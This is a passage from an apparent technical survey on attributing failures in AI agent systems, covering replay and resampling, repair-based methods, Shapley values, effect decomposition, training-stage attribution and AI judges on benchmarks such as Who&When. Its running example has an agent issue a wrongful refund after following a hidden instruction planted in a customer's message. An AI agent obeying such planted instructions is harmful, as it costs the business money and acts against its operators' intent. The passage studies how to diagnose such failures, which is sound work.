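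An organisation that runs its own model has more control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes open-source server software that stops batch size from affecting the model's output. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem, although it can slow the server down. In a small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced all 34 calls to a model on a server they controlled, but none of four calls to a hosted model, even though they requested the same seed each time.

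A replay doesn't have to match the original run exactly if the analyst compares rates. The insurer mainly needs unedited replays to end in refusal about as often as the original process would have. It can then measure how much a change affects that rate.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*, which introduced the example of the wrongful refund, applies this idea to agents. Shah writes a run as

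$$\tau = [s_0, (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_n, o_n), y],$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $a_k$ is the agent's action at step $k$, $o_k$ is the result that comes back from the tool, and $y$ is the outcome, scored from 0 to 1. The model draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on the state $s_k$, which includes its instructions, its tools and all earlier messages. The run is therefore a structural causal model. Shah defines five interventions, which would work as follows in the refund case.

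| Intervention | Example |
|---|---|
| Resample the action | The same model decides again from the same state |
| Force an action | The analyst makes the agent decline the refund |
| Replace an observation | The order lookup reports that the order is not refundable |
| Edit the context | The analyst deletes the hidden instruction from the customer's message |
| Swap the model | Another model takes over from this step onward |

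After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later decisions again, and the analyst repeats the run to get a distribution of outcomes. Swapping the model comes closest to measuring what one model contributed, because the replacement serves as the baseline. The analyst must be careful when editing the context if the original action has already changed something in the world. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against pairing a corrected history with a damaged state. For example, if the analyst deletes the refund from the agent's history but leaves the money missing from the account, the agent faces a situation the corrected history would not have produced.

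Resampling is the basis of Shah's method for finding the step that mattered. It changes nothing except the luck of the draw, so it measures how much the outcome depended on the decision made at that point. The difficulty is that deciding again at an early step also re-rolls every later one. Suppose an analyst resamples each step of the refund run 100 times and gets these invented results:

| Step from which the agent decides again | Runs that end in a wrongful refund |
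|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40 |
| Decide to refund | 40 |
| Call the refund tool | 100 |
| Write the confirmation | 100 |

Restarting the run from either the lookup or the decision cuts the refund rate from 100% to 40%, but that doesn't make the two steps equally important. There was nothing wrong with the lookup. Restarting from it lowers the rate only because the agent then makes the decision again.

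Shah's answer is the "point of commitment", the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than statistical uncertainty can explain (formally, the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero). Here it is the decision to refund. Once the agent has made that decision, repeating the later steps does not change the outcome.

The point of commitment is the last chance to avoid the refund, but the problem may have begun earlier. The hidden instruction was in the customer's message from the start, and the analyst would have to edit the context to measure its effect. An analyst who makes too few reruns can also place the point too early. If deciding again at a late step would avoid the refund one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance that ten reruns from that step would all end in the refund.

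Shah tested the method on synthetic systems with planted causes, where the correct answer was known. In a three-step system where the middle step determined the outcome, the method identified that step. In a system that failed only if two steps both went wrong, assessing each step separately overstated their total contribution, and Shah used Shapley values to split the credit between them. These systems are much simpler than a deployed agent, and the demonstrations use mocked tools, so the method's accuracy on real failures is still unknown.

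### Testing a cause by repairing it

Resampling asks the same model to decide again. Another approach is to put a better action in the step's place and see whether the run succeeds. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model propose $K$ corrections to each step of a failed run. The step's responsibility score is

$$\mathrm{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \mathbf{1}[\text{the run succeeds after correction } k].$$

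The score is 1 if any of the corrections makes the run succeed and 0 if none does. With three corrections per step, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate ranged from 21.9% on hard web-search questions to 52.4% on school mathematics. On programming tasks it repaired 41.2%, well below the 80.3% from Self-Refine, a simpler method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer. But CausalFlow's repairs were smaller, which makes it easier to see what changed.

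These results are better evidence that the runs could be repaired than that the method found the causes of failure. CausalFlow executed the corrected run only on the programming tasks. On the other three benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the correction would have worked. The prompt for corrections included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the corrections' success rate fell by 21 percentage points on the web-search questions and 6 points on medical browsing, but rose by 6 points on programming.

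Recording a run can affect it. CausalFlow requires agents to write their steps in a structured form. The agent's initial accuracy on school mathematics was 75.0% with this requirement and 88.1% without it. Some of the failures CausalFlow repaired might therefore not have happened in ordinary use.

Taking the best of several attempts also makes success by chance more likely. If a run would succeed on 20% of reruns without any correction, at least one of three reruns will succeed 49% of the time. *ReplayRCA* controls for this with placebo reruns that repeat the original action. It tested 13 models on 62 failures from a simulated retailer's back office, and the best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo.

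DoVer divides a failed run into separate attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan. For each attempt, a language model reads the log, identifies a likely mistake and writes a repair, such as a clearer instruction or a revised plan. DoVer then restores the run to the point of the suspected mistake, applies the repair and continues from there three times. With a general-purpose team of agents, 18% of repaired attempts succeeded on two harder sets of tasks and 28% on an easier set. With a different team on mathematics problems, 49% succeeded.

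DoVer compares the repaired runs with the original failure, so these rates include any runs that would have succeeded on a second try without the repair. That share may be small. *ReplayRCA* cites work by Luan and colleagues in which unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures, though on a different dataset.

DoVer usefully separates a wrong suspicion from an inadequate test. It counts a suspicion as refuted only if the agents carried out the repair in at least two of the three runs and still made little progress. In one case, the suspected problem was that an agent had failed to open a file, but the agent had already opened it, and telling it to do so again did not help. In another, the repair was to have an agent jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for doing that, so the result was inconclusive. Between 29% and 67% of tests on the three general sets were inconclusive.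 After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

### Why a successful repair may not identify the cause

DoVer often found several repairs that could each make the same failed run succeed. This is a problem for any method that attributes a failure to a single component or step. Research on failure attribution, the task of identifying the component or step responsible for a failed run, usually looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. A successful repair shows only that changing a step would have helped. The original step may not have been a mistake, and correcting an earlier mistake may also have worked.

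Take a claim on which the reader misread the date, the model recommended refusal and the clerk left the refusal unchanged. Correcting the date, forcing the model to recommend payment or having the clerk overturn the refusal would each get the claim paid, but the decisive error is the reader's. The model's recommendation may have been reasonable given the date it received. With that date, recommending payment would mean ignoring the policy's terms, and training the model to do that would probably make it worse.

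A repair can also succeed because it adds information that the original step never had. Someone who knows the right answer can insert it at almost any step in a run, so it is a concern that CausalFlow's prompts contain the answer. *ReplayRCA* limits this problem by allowing only one replacement action and discarding free-text explanations, so the model that proposes the repair cannot pass a plan to the agent.

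Similar caution is needed when correcting a step doesn't prevent the failure. The correction may have been poor, or the failure may have had more than one sufficient cause, as when an outdated payment limit would also have caused the refusal.

The choice of repair matters less if the analyst removes a step's content instead of improving it. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this Turn Surgery. The researchers took conversations in which users revealed a task bit by bit and the model did worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", then replayed the recorded user messages and had the model write its later replies again.

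In 63.7% of 237 such conversations, removing at least one reply improved the final score. Among the 157 with a pass-or-fail result, 48.4% had a reply whose removal turned failure into success. Because Li and colleagues tested about six replies per conversation, some of these improvements could be due to chance. When they reran 60 of the tests with the strongest effects twice more at temperature zero, only 43 gave the same result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times. In 40 conversations, they compared edited replays with unedited ones, and the edits still raised the average score by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are good evidence that earlier replies can do harm, but weaker evidence that any particular reply did.

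Li and colleagues also replayed successful conversations, which most repair methods leave out. Replacing all of the model's earlier replies fixed 303 of 595 failures but caused 195 of 1,329 successes to fail. Replaying only the failures would have missed those 195. Similarly, an insurer that replays only refused claims will miss the people whose claims were paid because of the model, so it should also replay a sample of paid claims.

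### Where replay stops working

If a replay of the refund run called the real payment tool, it would send the customer another refund. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope. Recorded replies can stand in for a tool as long as the agent makes the same calls as before, but a changed step may lead it to make a call that has no recorded reply. A working test copy of the payment system would solve this for the insurer's own tools, but not for outside services that have changed since the original run. Liu and Li list such changes as a limit on replay, along with hidden state and irreversible operations.

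Analysts also tend to drop runs they cannot reproduce. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports that replays sometimes diverge from the original because of timing. It retries these up to three times and excludes those that still fail. Such exclusions can badly skew a sample. Under the declared settings, Liu and Lu reproduced all 41 AppWorld runs with at most one login but only 1 of the 30 with more. An analyst who kept only the faithful replays would learn almost nothing about the more complicated runs.

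People are even harder to replay. Turn Surgery keeps the users' messages unchanged, although a user might have written something else after a different reply. For the insurer, the difficulty depends on the direction of the change. Clerks review only refusals, so if the analyst changes a recommendation from "refuse" to "pay", no clerk is involved and the replay can run to the end. If the analyst changes "pay" to "refuse", the claim would have gone to a clerk, but no clerk ever saw it. The insurer cannot simply apply the current 60% overturn rate, because it comes from claims that were probably harder.

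The cost depends mainly on the length of the runs. CausalFlow's experiments cost about $130 in model calls, but most of its tasks were short. The failures in *ReplayRCA* average 66 steps, so resampling every step 20 times would take an average of 1,320 partial reruns per failure. Testing only suspected steps, as DoVer does, is far cheaper, but it relies on a judge to pick the right steps from the log alone.

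A replay can show that a different recommendation would have led to payment. Because it covers only the software, it can't show how the refusal affected the policyholder over the following months. Some people will appeal and win, while others will pay the bill themselves or put off a repair they cannot afford. To estimate those effects, the insurer has to follow policyholders over time.

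## Dividing an outcome among several components

Replays usually change one component at a time, which double-counts bad outcomes that need errors by two components. Each of the insurer's 120 wrong refusals needed one error by the model and another by a clerk. Replacing either with a faultless version would prevent all 120, so the two effects add up to 240.

The insurer could instead start with a faultless model and faultless reviewers, then swap in each real component separately. The real model causes no wrong refusals when the reviewers are faultless, because they catch its errors. The real reviewers cause none either when the model is faultless, because they have no wrong recommendations to miss. Neither component then seems to account for any of the wrong refusals. Shah describes the same problem for the steps of an agent's run.

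### The Shapley value

The usual solution comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how members of a group might share what they produce together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. The analyst imagines putting the components in place one by one, records how much the outcome changes as each arrives, and averages those changes over every possible order. For a set $N$ of $n$ components, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

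$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the outcome when the components in $S$ are in place and baseline versions fill the other positions. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

The model and the clerks can be added in only two orders. In either order, the first one added contributes 0 wrong refusals and the second contributes 120, so each averages 60 across the two orders.

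The same calculation works when two changes have opposite effects. When the insurer replaced the old rules with the model, wrong refusals rose from 90 to 120, even though clerks overturned 60% of wrong recommendations, up from 55%.

| Order of the two changes | Due to the new recommender | Due to the clerks' new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender changes first | 90 → 135, or +45 | 135 → 120, or −15 |
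| Clerks change first | 80 → 120, or +40 | 90 → 80, or −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +42.5 | −12.5 |

The averages add up to the total effect of +30. The Shapley value is halfway between the two competing direct effects, +45 and +40, which came from choosing different orders.

Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, list the four properties that single out the Shapley value among possible rules:

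- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two components that always add the same amount receive the same share.
- **Dummy player:** a component that never changes the outcome receives 0.
- **Linearity:** if an outcome is the sum of two others, such as January's and February's refusals, each component's share is the sum of its shares of those two.

These properties make the division consistent. They don't guarantee that a component's share predicts what would happen if somebody repaired it.

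### Estimating it by sampling

Shah's test of Shapley values used the synthetic system that fails only if two steps both go wrong. In this test, $v(S)$ is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in $S$ keep their recorded actions and the system resamples the others. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about 0 for the third. They add up to 0.909, and the true total is 0.91. By symmetry, the exact share of each important step is 0.455, so their estimates were off by at most 0.015.

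An exact calculation needs the outcome for every combination of components. Three components have 8 combinations, but 20 have more than a million. Shah therefore uses permutation sampling, which averages over randomly chosen orders of the components. Shah pairs each order with its reverse, so a component that comes early in one comes late in the other.

Each order uses new reruns, even if an earlier order included the same combination. Reusing the stored result would take less computation, but it would hide the random variation in that result and make the estimate look more certain than it is. Shah also rejects the common shortcut of stopping partway through an order, because it can skip an important late step.

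This still takes many reruns. One order of 20 steps needs 21 values of $v$, so 100 orders with 20 reruns for each value would take 42,000. Shah's software limits the number of reruns, but fewer reruns mean wider margins of error.

### Swapping an agent's modules

When a system has only a few large components, analysts can test every combination. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents with four modules. Planning breaks a task into parts, reasoning works out what to do next, action turns that into commands, and reflection looks for the cause of failures. The paper's benchmark, CapaBench, starts with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in all four modules, then substitutes a test model into every possible subset of them, for 16 combinations in total. Here $v(S)$ is the agent's success rate when the test model runs the modules in $S$.

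Yang and colleagues tested nine models, all now several generations old, on more than 1,500 tasks. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much a model's contribution can depend on the job:

| | Theorem proving | Operating-system tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the default model throughout | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Success with Claude throughout | 85.3% | 60.8% |
| Share due to planning, in percentage points | +1.2 | +7.8 |
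| Share due to reasoning | +5.7 | +45.8 |
| Share due to action | +66.0 | +7.1 |
| Share due to reflection | +6.9 | −0.8 |

A larger model can also make the agent worse. On ticket booking, replacing the default model with Llama 3 70B in every module cut the success rate from 19.9% to 1.6%. The action module contributed −27.5 points to this change, and small gains from other modules partly offset that loss.

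Yang and colleagues used the Shapley values to choose a model for each module. On four of the seven task groups, this mixture did better than any single model used in all four modules. On online shopping, it succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the best single model. On mathematics, however, it scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% scored by Qwen 2.5 in all four modules. Each Shapley value comes from combinations of one test model with the default model, so it may not predict how well several strong models will work together.

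### The choice of default

To see how much the default model mattered, Yang and colleagues repeated the robot-control tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default. The sizes of the shares changed. For each module, they then checked every pair of test models to see whether the same one still ranked higher. It did for 92% of pairs on reasoning, 86% on action, 72% on planning and 58% on reflection. Unrelated rankings would agree on about half of the pairs, so the ranking on reflection depended heavily on the default. Yang and colleagues report an overall rate of 85%, although the four rates average 77%.

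Each component's share of the insurer's wrong refusals also depends on the baseline. Suppose 18 of the 120 wrong refusals began with a misread field, and the baseline reader and clerks make no errors. If the baseline model never refuses a valid claim, those 18 refusals required errors by the reader, the model and the clerks, so each receives 6. The other 102 required errors by only the model and the clerks, so each receives 51. The totals are 6 for the reader, 57 for the model and 57 for the clerks.

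Now suppose the baseline model applies the policy correctly to whatever fields it receives. It would also recommend refusal on the 18 misread claims, so the reader and the clerks share those refusals equally. The totals become 9 for the reader, 51 for the model and 60 for the clerks. This baseline seems better for judging the model's supplier, since the model never receives the original invoice.

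The analyst must also specify how the components are connected in each combination. According to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent system's performance depends crucially on its workflow, communication paths and handling of intermediate results, not just on which agents are present. For example, a clerk who can open the invoice is effectively a different component from one who sees only the extracted fields.

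### A bank's forecast error

The calculation is much cheaper when a formula combines the components' outputs. Mei and Lin, who work at JPMorgan Chase but wrote in a personal capacity, study groups of models that forecast losses on loans. One model predicts defaults, another predicts loss severity (the share of the balance the bank loses on a default), and a third predicts how much borrowers will repay early. For each loan and period,

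$$\text{expected loss} = \text{balance still owed} \times \text{probability of default} \times \text{loss severity}.$$

The prepayment model affects the balance. When a forecast differs greatly from the actual loss, developers, validators and regulators often need to know how much each model contributed to the gap.

A common approach, called walk analysis, replaces one model's predictions with what actually happened, then the next model's, and attributes each change to the model just replaced. The result depends on the order of replacement. Mei and Lin illustrate this with a sales forecast of 16 units at $2 each, or $32, when the shop actually sold 10 units at $1 each, or $10. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the $22 gap to price, while correcting the volume first attributes only $10 to it. The $6 difference is the extra dollar on the six extra units, which results from both errors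 together and is attributed to whichever one the analyst corrects first. Averaging the two orders gives $13 for price and $9 for volume.

Suppose a bank uses three models to forecast losses on a loan portfolio with a scheduled balance of $100 million. The first predicts that borrowers will repay 10% of the balance early, the second that 3% of the remaining balance will default, and the third that the bank will lose 50% of the defaulted amount. The actual figures are 20%, 2% and 40%.

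| Forecasts used, with actual values for the rest | Loss ($ thousand) |
|---|---|
| None (the actual loss) | 640 |
| Default | 960 |
| Severity | 800 |
| Prepayment | 720 |
| Default and severity | 1,200 |
| Default and prepayment | 1,080 |
| Severity and prepayment | 900 |
| All three (the forecast loss) | 1,350 |

The gap is $710,000. The default model's share, in thousands of dollars, is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(960-640) + \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl[(1200-800)+(1080-720)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{3}(1350-900) \approx 383.$$

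The same calculation gives about 213 for severity and 113 for prepayment. A walk analysis could have attributed between 320 and 450 to the default model, depending on the order. Mei and Lin also adapt a logarithmic method, which suits quantities that multiply together. It gives almost the same results for these figures (386, 212 and 112).

A bank learns the actual severity only when a loan defaults. For the other loans, Mei and Lin set the actual severity equal to the forecast, so they attribute none of the gap on those loans to the severity model.

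Recombination for 40,000 loans over 24 months takes at most a second or two, because the bank has already stored every model's predictions. The insurer can't recombine stored outputs, because if the reader extracts a different date, the language model receives a different input and has to run again. The bank's case is also simpler because it concerns an error in a forecast, which doesn't itself make anyone default.

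*CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) separates the money a financial agent loses in a simulation through its own decisions from losses caused by infrastructure faults. It calculates the infrastructure effect from an exact identity rather than Shapley values, then checks the software by confirming that the shares add up.

### Redundant components

The main objection to the Shapley value is that it gives credit to components that nobody would miss. You proves this with two models that respond identically to every input. Either model alone achieves a score of 1, and using both adds nothing, so

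$$v(\varnothing)=0, \qquad v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

The first model's Shapley value is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The other model also receives 1/2 by symmetry, although removing either one alone would not change the outcome. With $k$ identical models, each would receive $1/k$, because only the first to arrive adds anything.

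The problem applies to harm as well as credit. The insurer's model and clerks each received half of the 120 refusals because both had to make an error. If a faulty model and an outdated payment limit would each have caused a refusal alone, they would also receive half each. These equal shares hide opposite consequences for repair:

| | Both errors are needed | Either error is enough |
|---|---|---|
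| Harm prevented by fixing one component | All | None |
| Harm caused by adding one faulty component to a faultless pipeline | None | All |
| Shapley value of each component | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility of each component | 1 | 1/2 |

Steps within a single run can be redundant too. In the earlier refund example, the agent issued the refund 40% of the time when it decided again. Keeping either the recorded decision or the recorded tool call would guarantee the refund, so the two steps would split the remaining 60 percentage points equally, and the tool call would receive 30 for carrying out a decision already made. An analyst can avoid this by treating a decision and its mechanical execution as one step.

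You's paper also reports a simulation of a dominant model, an exact copy of it and a specialist. The Shapley value gave the copy a lot of credit and the specialist little. By the paper's own measure, which tests whether a mixture of other models could reproduce a model's responses, the copy had almost no uniqueness and the specialist had the most. But uniqueness doesn't measure usefulness. The paper proves that a model with stable, distinctive behaviour can have the same uniqueness score as one that reacts erratically to small changes.

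The right measure therefore depends on the decision. An insurer deciding whether to withdraw or repair one component should compare outcomes with and without that change, with everything else unchanged. If the insurer wants to know whether its other models could replace a particular model, You's measure is more relevant. The Shapley value is useful when several parties must divide a cost or a reward and their shares have to add up to the total.

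A measure that takes less computation can help decide where to look first. *SETA* (2026) compares a system's behaviour on original and altered inputs and scores each module by how far it deviates when the whole system fails. This score is partly a correlation. A module could score highly because it received a bad input from an earlier module, so the insurer would still need an intervention to confirm the cause.

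### Dividing an effect by its route

An analyst may care more about how one action led to an outcome than about which components share it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides an action's effect into the part that occurs through the later actions of people and AI systems and the part that occurs through changes in the environment.

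Their main example is another simulated case in which an AI and a clinician treat sepsis and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had about an 82% chance of success. Part of this improvement would have come from the drugs, and part from the different decisions the clinician and the AI would have made afterwards.

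To separate the two, the method adds a hybrid scenario in which the patient still receives the original treatment at step 10, but the clinician and the AI later act as they would have acted after the alternative. Let $y$ be the recorded outcome (0 for failure), $Y_a$ the outcome under the alternative and $Y_I$ the outcome in the hybrid. Then, given everything in the record,

$$E[Y_a]-y = \bigl(E[Y_I]-y\bigr) + \bigl(E[Y_a]-E[Y_I]\bigr).$$

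The first bracket is the effect through later decisions, about 0.374, or 45.6% of the total. The second is the effect through the patient's condition, about 0.446, or 54.4%. If the patient's part were measured with everyone's later decisions fixed as recorded, the two parts would not generally add up to the total, for the same reason that the insurer had direct effects of both +45 and +40.

Triantafyllou and colleagues then used the Shapley value to divide the decision part between the clinician and the AI. They examined 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have prevented a simulated failure. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode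 it.

The division by route is especially relevant to embedded models. In another simulation, a language model instructed two agents that collected and delivered objects. Making one agent pick up a different object had the same total effect as making the language model order that pickup. But the language model's entire effect passed through the agents' later actions, because it could not move anything itself. Similarly, the insurer's model cannot pay or refuse a claim without the rest of the pipeline.

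All these figures rely on an assumption about chance. Many structural causal models can fit the same observed behaviour but give different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose among them by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that the values of each variable have an order and, in any given circumstances, a higher random draw never produces a lower value. For example, suppose patients' results are ordered from worse to better. If one draw gives a patient a better result than a second draw would under the same treatment, it can't give a worse result than the second draw under another treatment.

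Data on how patients responded cannot test this assumption, because some model that satisfies it will fit any such data. In the sepsis simulation, Triantafyllou and colleagues tried five other orderings of the variables and reached similar conclusions, which shows only that the choice of ordering mattered little there. For yes-or-no outcomes, noise monotonicity implies the monotonicity condition that narrows the probability of necessity to a single number, as their earlier work showed, and that condition was already doubtful for the insurer.

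### Dividing a model's effect among its training stages

Suppose the insurer's supplier trained the language model on general text and the insurer then fine-tuned it on old claims. If the model misreads a policy clause, the insurer may want to know which stage was responsible. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect as the difference between the finished model's performance and the performance it would have had if training had skipped that stage:

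$$\tau_S = \gamma(x,\theta_K) - \gamma(x,\theta_K^{-S}).$$

Here $\gamma$ measures performance on an input $x$, $\theta_K$ contains the finished model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and $\theta_K^{-S}$ contains the parameters it would have had without stage $S$. This is the effect of removing a stage. Unlike Shapley shares, the stages' true effects need not add up to the model's total performance.

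Retraining the model with each stage left out in turn would take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate how skipping one update would have changed the finished model by following the change in parameters through the remaining updates. They add up these estimates for all the updates in a stage. They can reuse the calculated parameter changes for any test input.

The estimate is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the effects of small changes add up. Its maximum error grows with the square of the size of the removed updates and exponentially with the amount of training that follows. Early stages, such as a supplier's original training, are therefore the hardest to assess.

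Zhang and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining models without particular stages. On handwritten digits, the estimated and actual effects had an average correlation of 0.95. On a model that classified hair colour in photographs of faces, the correlation rose from 0.55 for the first stage to 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third. On chest X-rays, it was 0.93 and 0.98 for the earlier stages but 0.74 for the last. A high correlation shows that the estimates rise and fall with the actual effects, but the estimates could still be too large or too small.

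The method can help repair a model. In the training photographs for the hair-colour task, blonde hair was correlated with gender. Zhang and colleagues identified the two stages that contributed most to the model's ability to predict gender, and retraining without them weakened that ability.

To convert a stage's effect on the model's score into a number of wrong refusals, the insurer would have to estimate how skipping the stage would change each recommendation, then send those recommendations through the rules and the clerks. It would also need a complete record of the supplier's training process. Zhang and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, so the method's accuracy on the original training of a large language model is unknown.

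## Using AI judges to find the step that went wrong

Replaying every step of a long run can take more than a thousand partial reruns, and some runs are impossible to replay. It takes less computation to give the recorded trace to a language model, known as a judge, and ask which step caused the failure. The judge only reads the trace, so unlike a replay, it can't send a second refund or change a customer's record. Human readers are slower. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts needed about 346 hours to annotate 289 runs.

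### The decisive error

Most of this research asks the judge for the decisive error. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write out the definition that the Who&When benchmark uses. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Take a failed run, keep everything before step $t$, replace the action at $t$ with a feasible correct one, and let the system continue. Call the new run $\tilde{\tau}^{(t)}$. The decisive error is at step

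$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(t)}) = 1\,\},$$

and the responsible agent is whichever one acted at that step.

This definition uses a correct action as its baseline, so it resembles the comparison that gave the insurer +120 wrong refusals, not the one that gave +30. Even if a judge blames the language model for a refusal, the old rules might have refused the same claim.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error differently, placing it at a later step if another component was responsible for catching the first mistake and failed to. In the earlier example of a misread date, the decisive error is the reader's under Who&When's definition, but it would be the clerk's under this one if the clerk's duties included checking dates.

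### Scores on Who&When

Who&When, published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. An algorithm assembled some of the systems, and people designed the others by hand. The benchmark's creators prompted judges in three ways:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log and names a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one step at a time and stops when it finds the decisive error.
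- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this until one step remains.

The best scores in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. Recent models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 50.8% of the algorithm-generated runs and 35.7% of the hand-crafted ones. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4% and 35.7%. The hand-crafted runs are harder partly because they average 29 steps, compared with 9 for the others. Every score on the hand-crafted runs is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests that only 28 of them were tested, so 35.7% would be 10 correct answers. According to Jin and colleagues, random guessing finds the right step in about 16% of the algorithm-generated runs and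 6% of the hand-crafted ones.

A judge can also do better with help organising the log. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, lists suspicious steps, and traces where the content of each suspicious step came from and where it went. This method found the right step in 52.7% of 184 runs and the right agent in 72.3%. The same model found the right step in only 17.9% when it read the log all at once.

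One of their examples shows what the map adds. An agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in the table when making a comparison at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. The count followed from the faulty comparison, so the error was at step 16.

Some of the latest methods mainly reduce cost. *CoLFA* (2026) improves accuracy by only 1.84% to 3.26% over the best competing method in each test, but it uses 66% to 90% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine the price of a model call.

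A model's internal activations may also contain information that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model. The classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated runs, while the model's own step-by-step answers found it in 12.7%. The comparison slightly favours the classifier, because it learned from labelled runs and could have picked up patterns in the labelling as well as signs of error.

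### Why later steps look worse

The first mistake in a run often looks harmless. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked on the wrong item at step 12 and reached an irrelevant page, and its attempts to recover also went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. Later steps inherit the mistake and can produce error messages, contradictions and repeated attempts, so a judge that scores each step separately tends to choose one that is too late. In the insurer's case, such a judge could miss the misread date, which looks like any other date, and choose the refusal that follows, which is plainly bad for the policyholder.

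Their method, SOAP, tries to pass suspicion back to the source. It first runs many failed traces through a language model and finds the main patterns in the model's internal representations of the steps. Most steps are ordinary, so SOAP gives a higher score $S(s_t)$ to a step that fits a chosen group of these patterns poorly. It then uses the model's attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on earlier text, to estimate how much each later step $t$ depends on an earlier step $i$. Next it averages the scores of the later steps, giving more weight to those that depend more on step $i$. If $A_i$ is this weighted average, the final score of step $i$ is

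$$S(s_i) + \gamma A_i,$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how much suspicion passes back. A harmless-looking step rises in the ranking if the suspicious steps after it depend heavily on it.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method found the right step. All the methods used the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The last two columns cover two agent systems from TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

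| Method | Who&When, algorithm-generated | Who&When, hand-crafted | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.5 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Step by step | 10.6 | 16.1 | 14.7 | 10.9 |
| Binary search | 2.7 | 13.8 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| OAT (learns from successful runs) | 16.7 | 10.1 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| ErrorProbe (traces back from symptoms) | 39.7 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
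| SOAP | 47.6 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 23.2 |

SOAP is the best method in every column, but ErrorProbe scored 28.3% on the Magentic-One runs when it used GPT-4o. SOAP scores steps without labels, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels from a fifth of the runs to choose its settings, so in practice it needs some labelled data.

Sometimes the log lacks the information needed to find the error. Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote but not everything it received, and Chen and colleagues think developers could not reliably find the error in at least 21% of its runs. On TraceElephant, which records both, their AI judge found the right step 30% of the time, but only 17% without the inputs and the system's configuration. Like the clerk, a judge reading the insurer's logs would need the original invoice to spot a misread date.

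### Long runs by real agents

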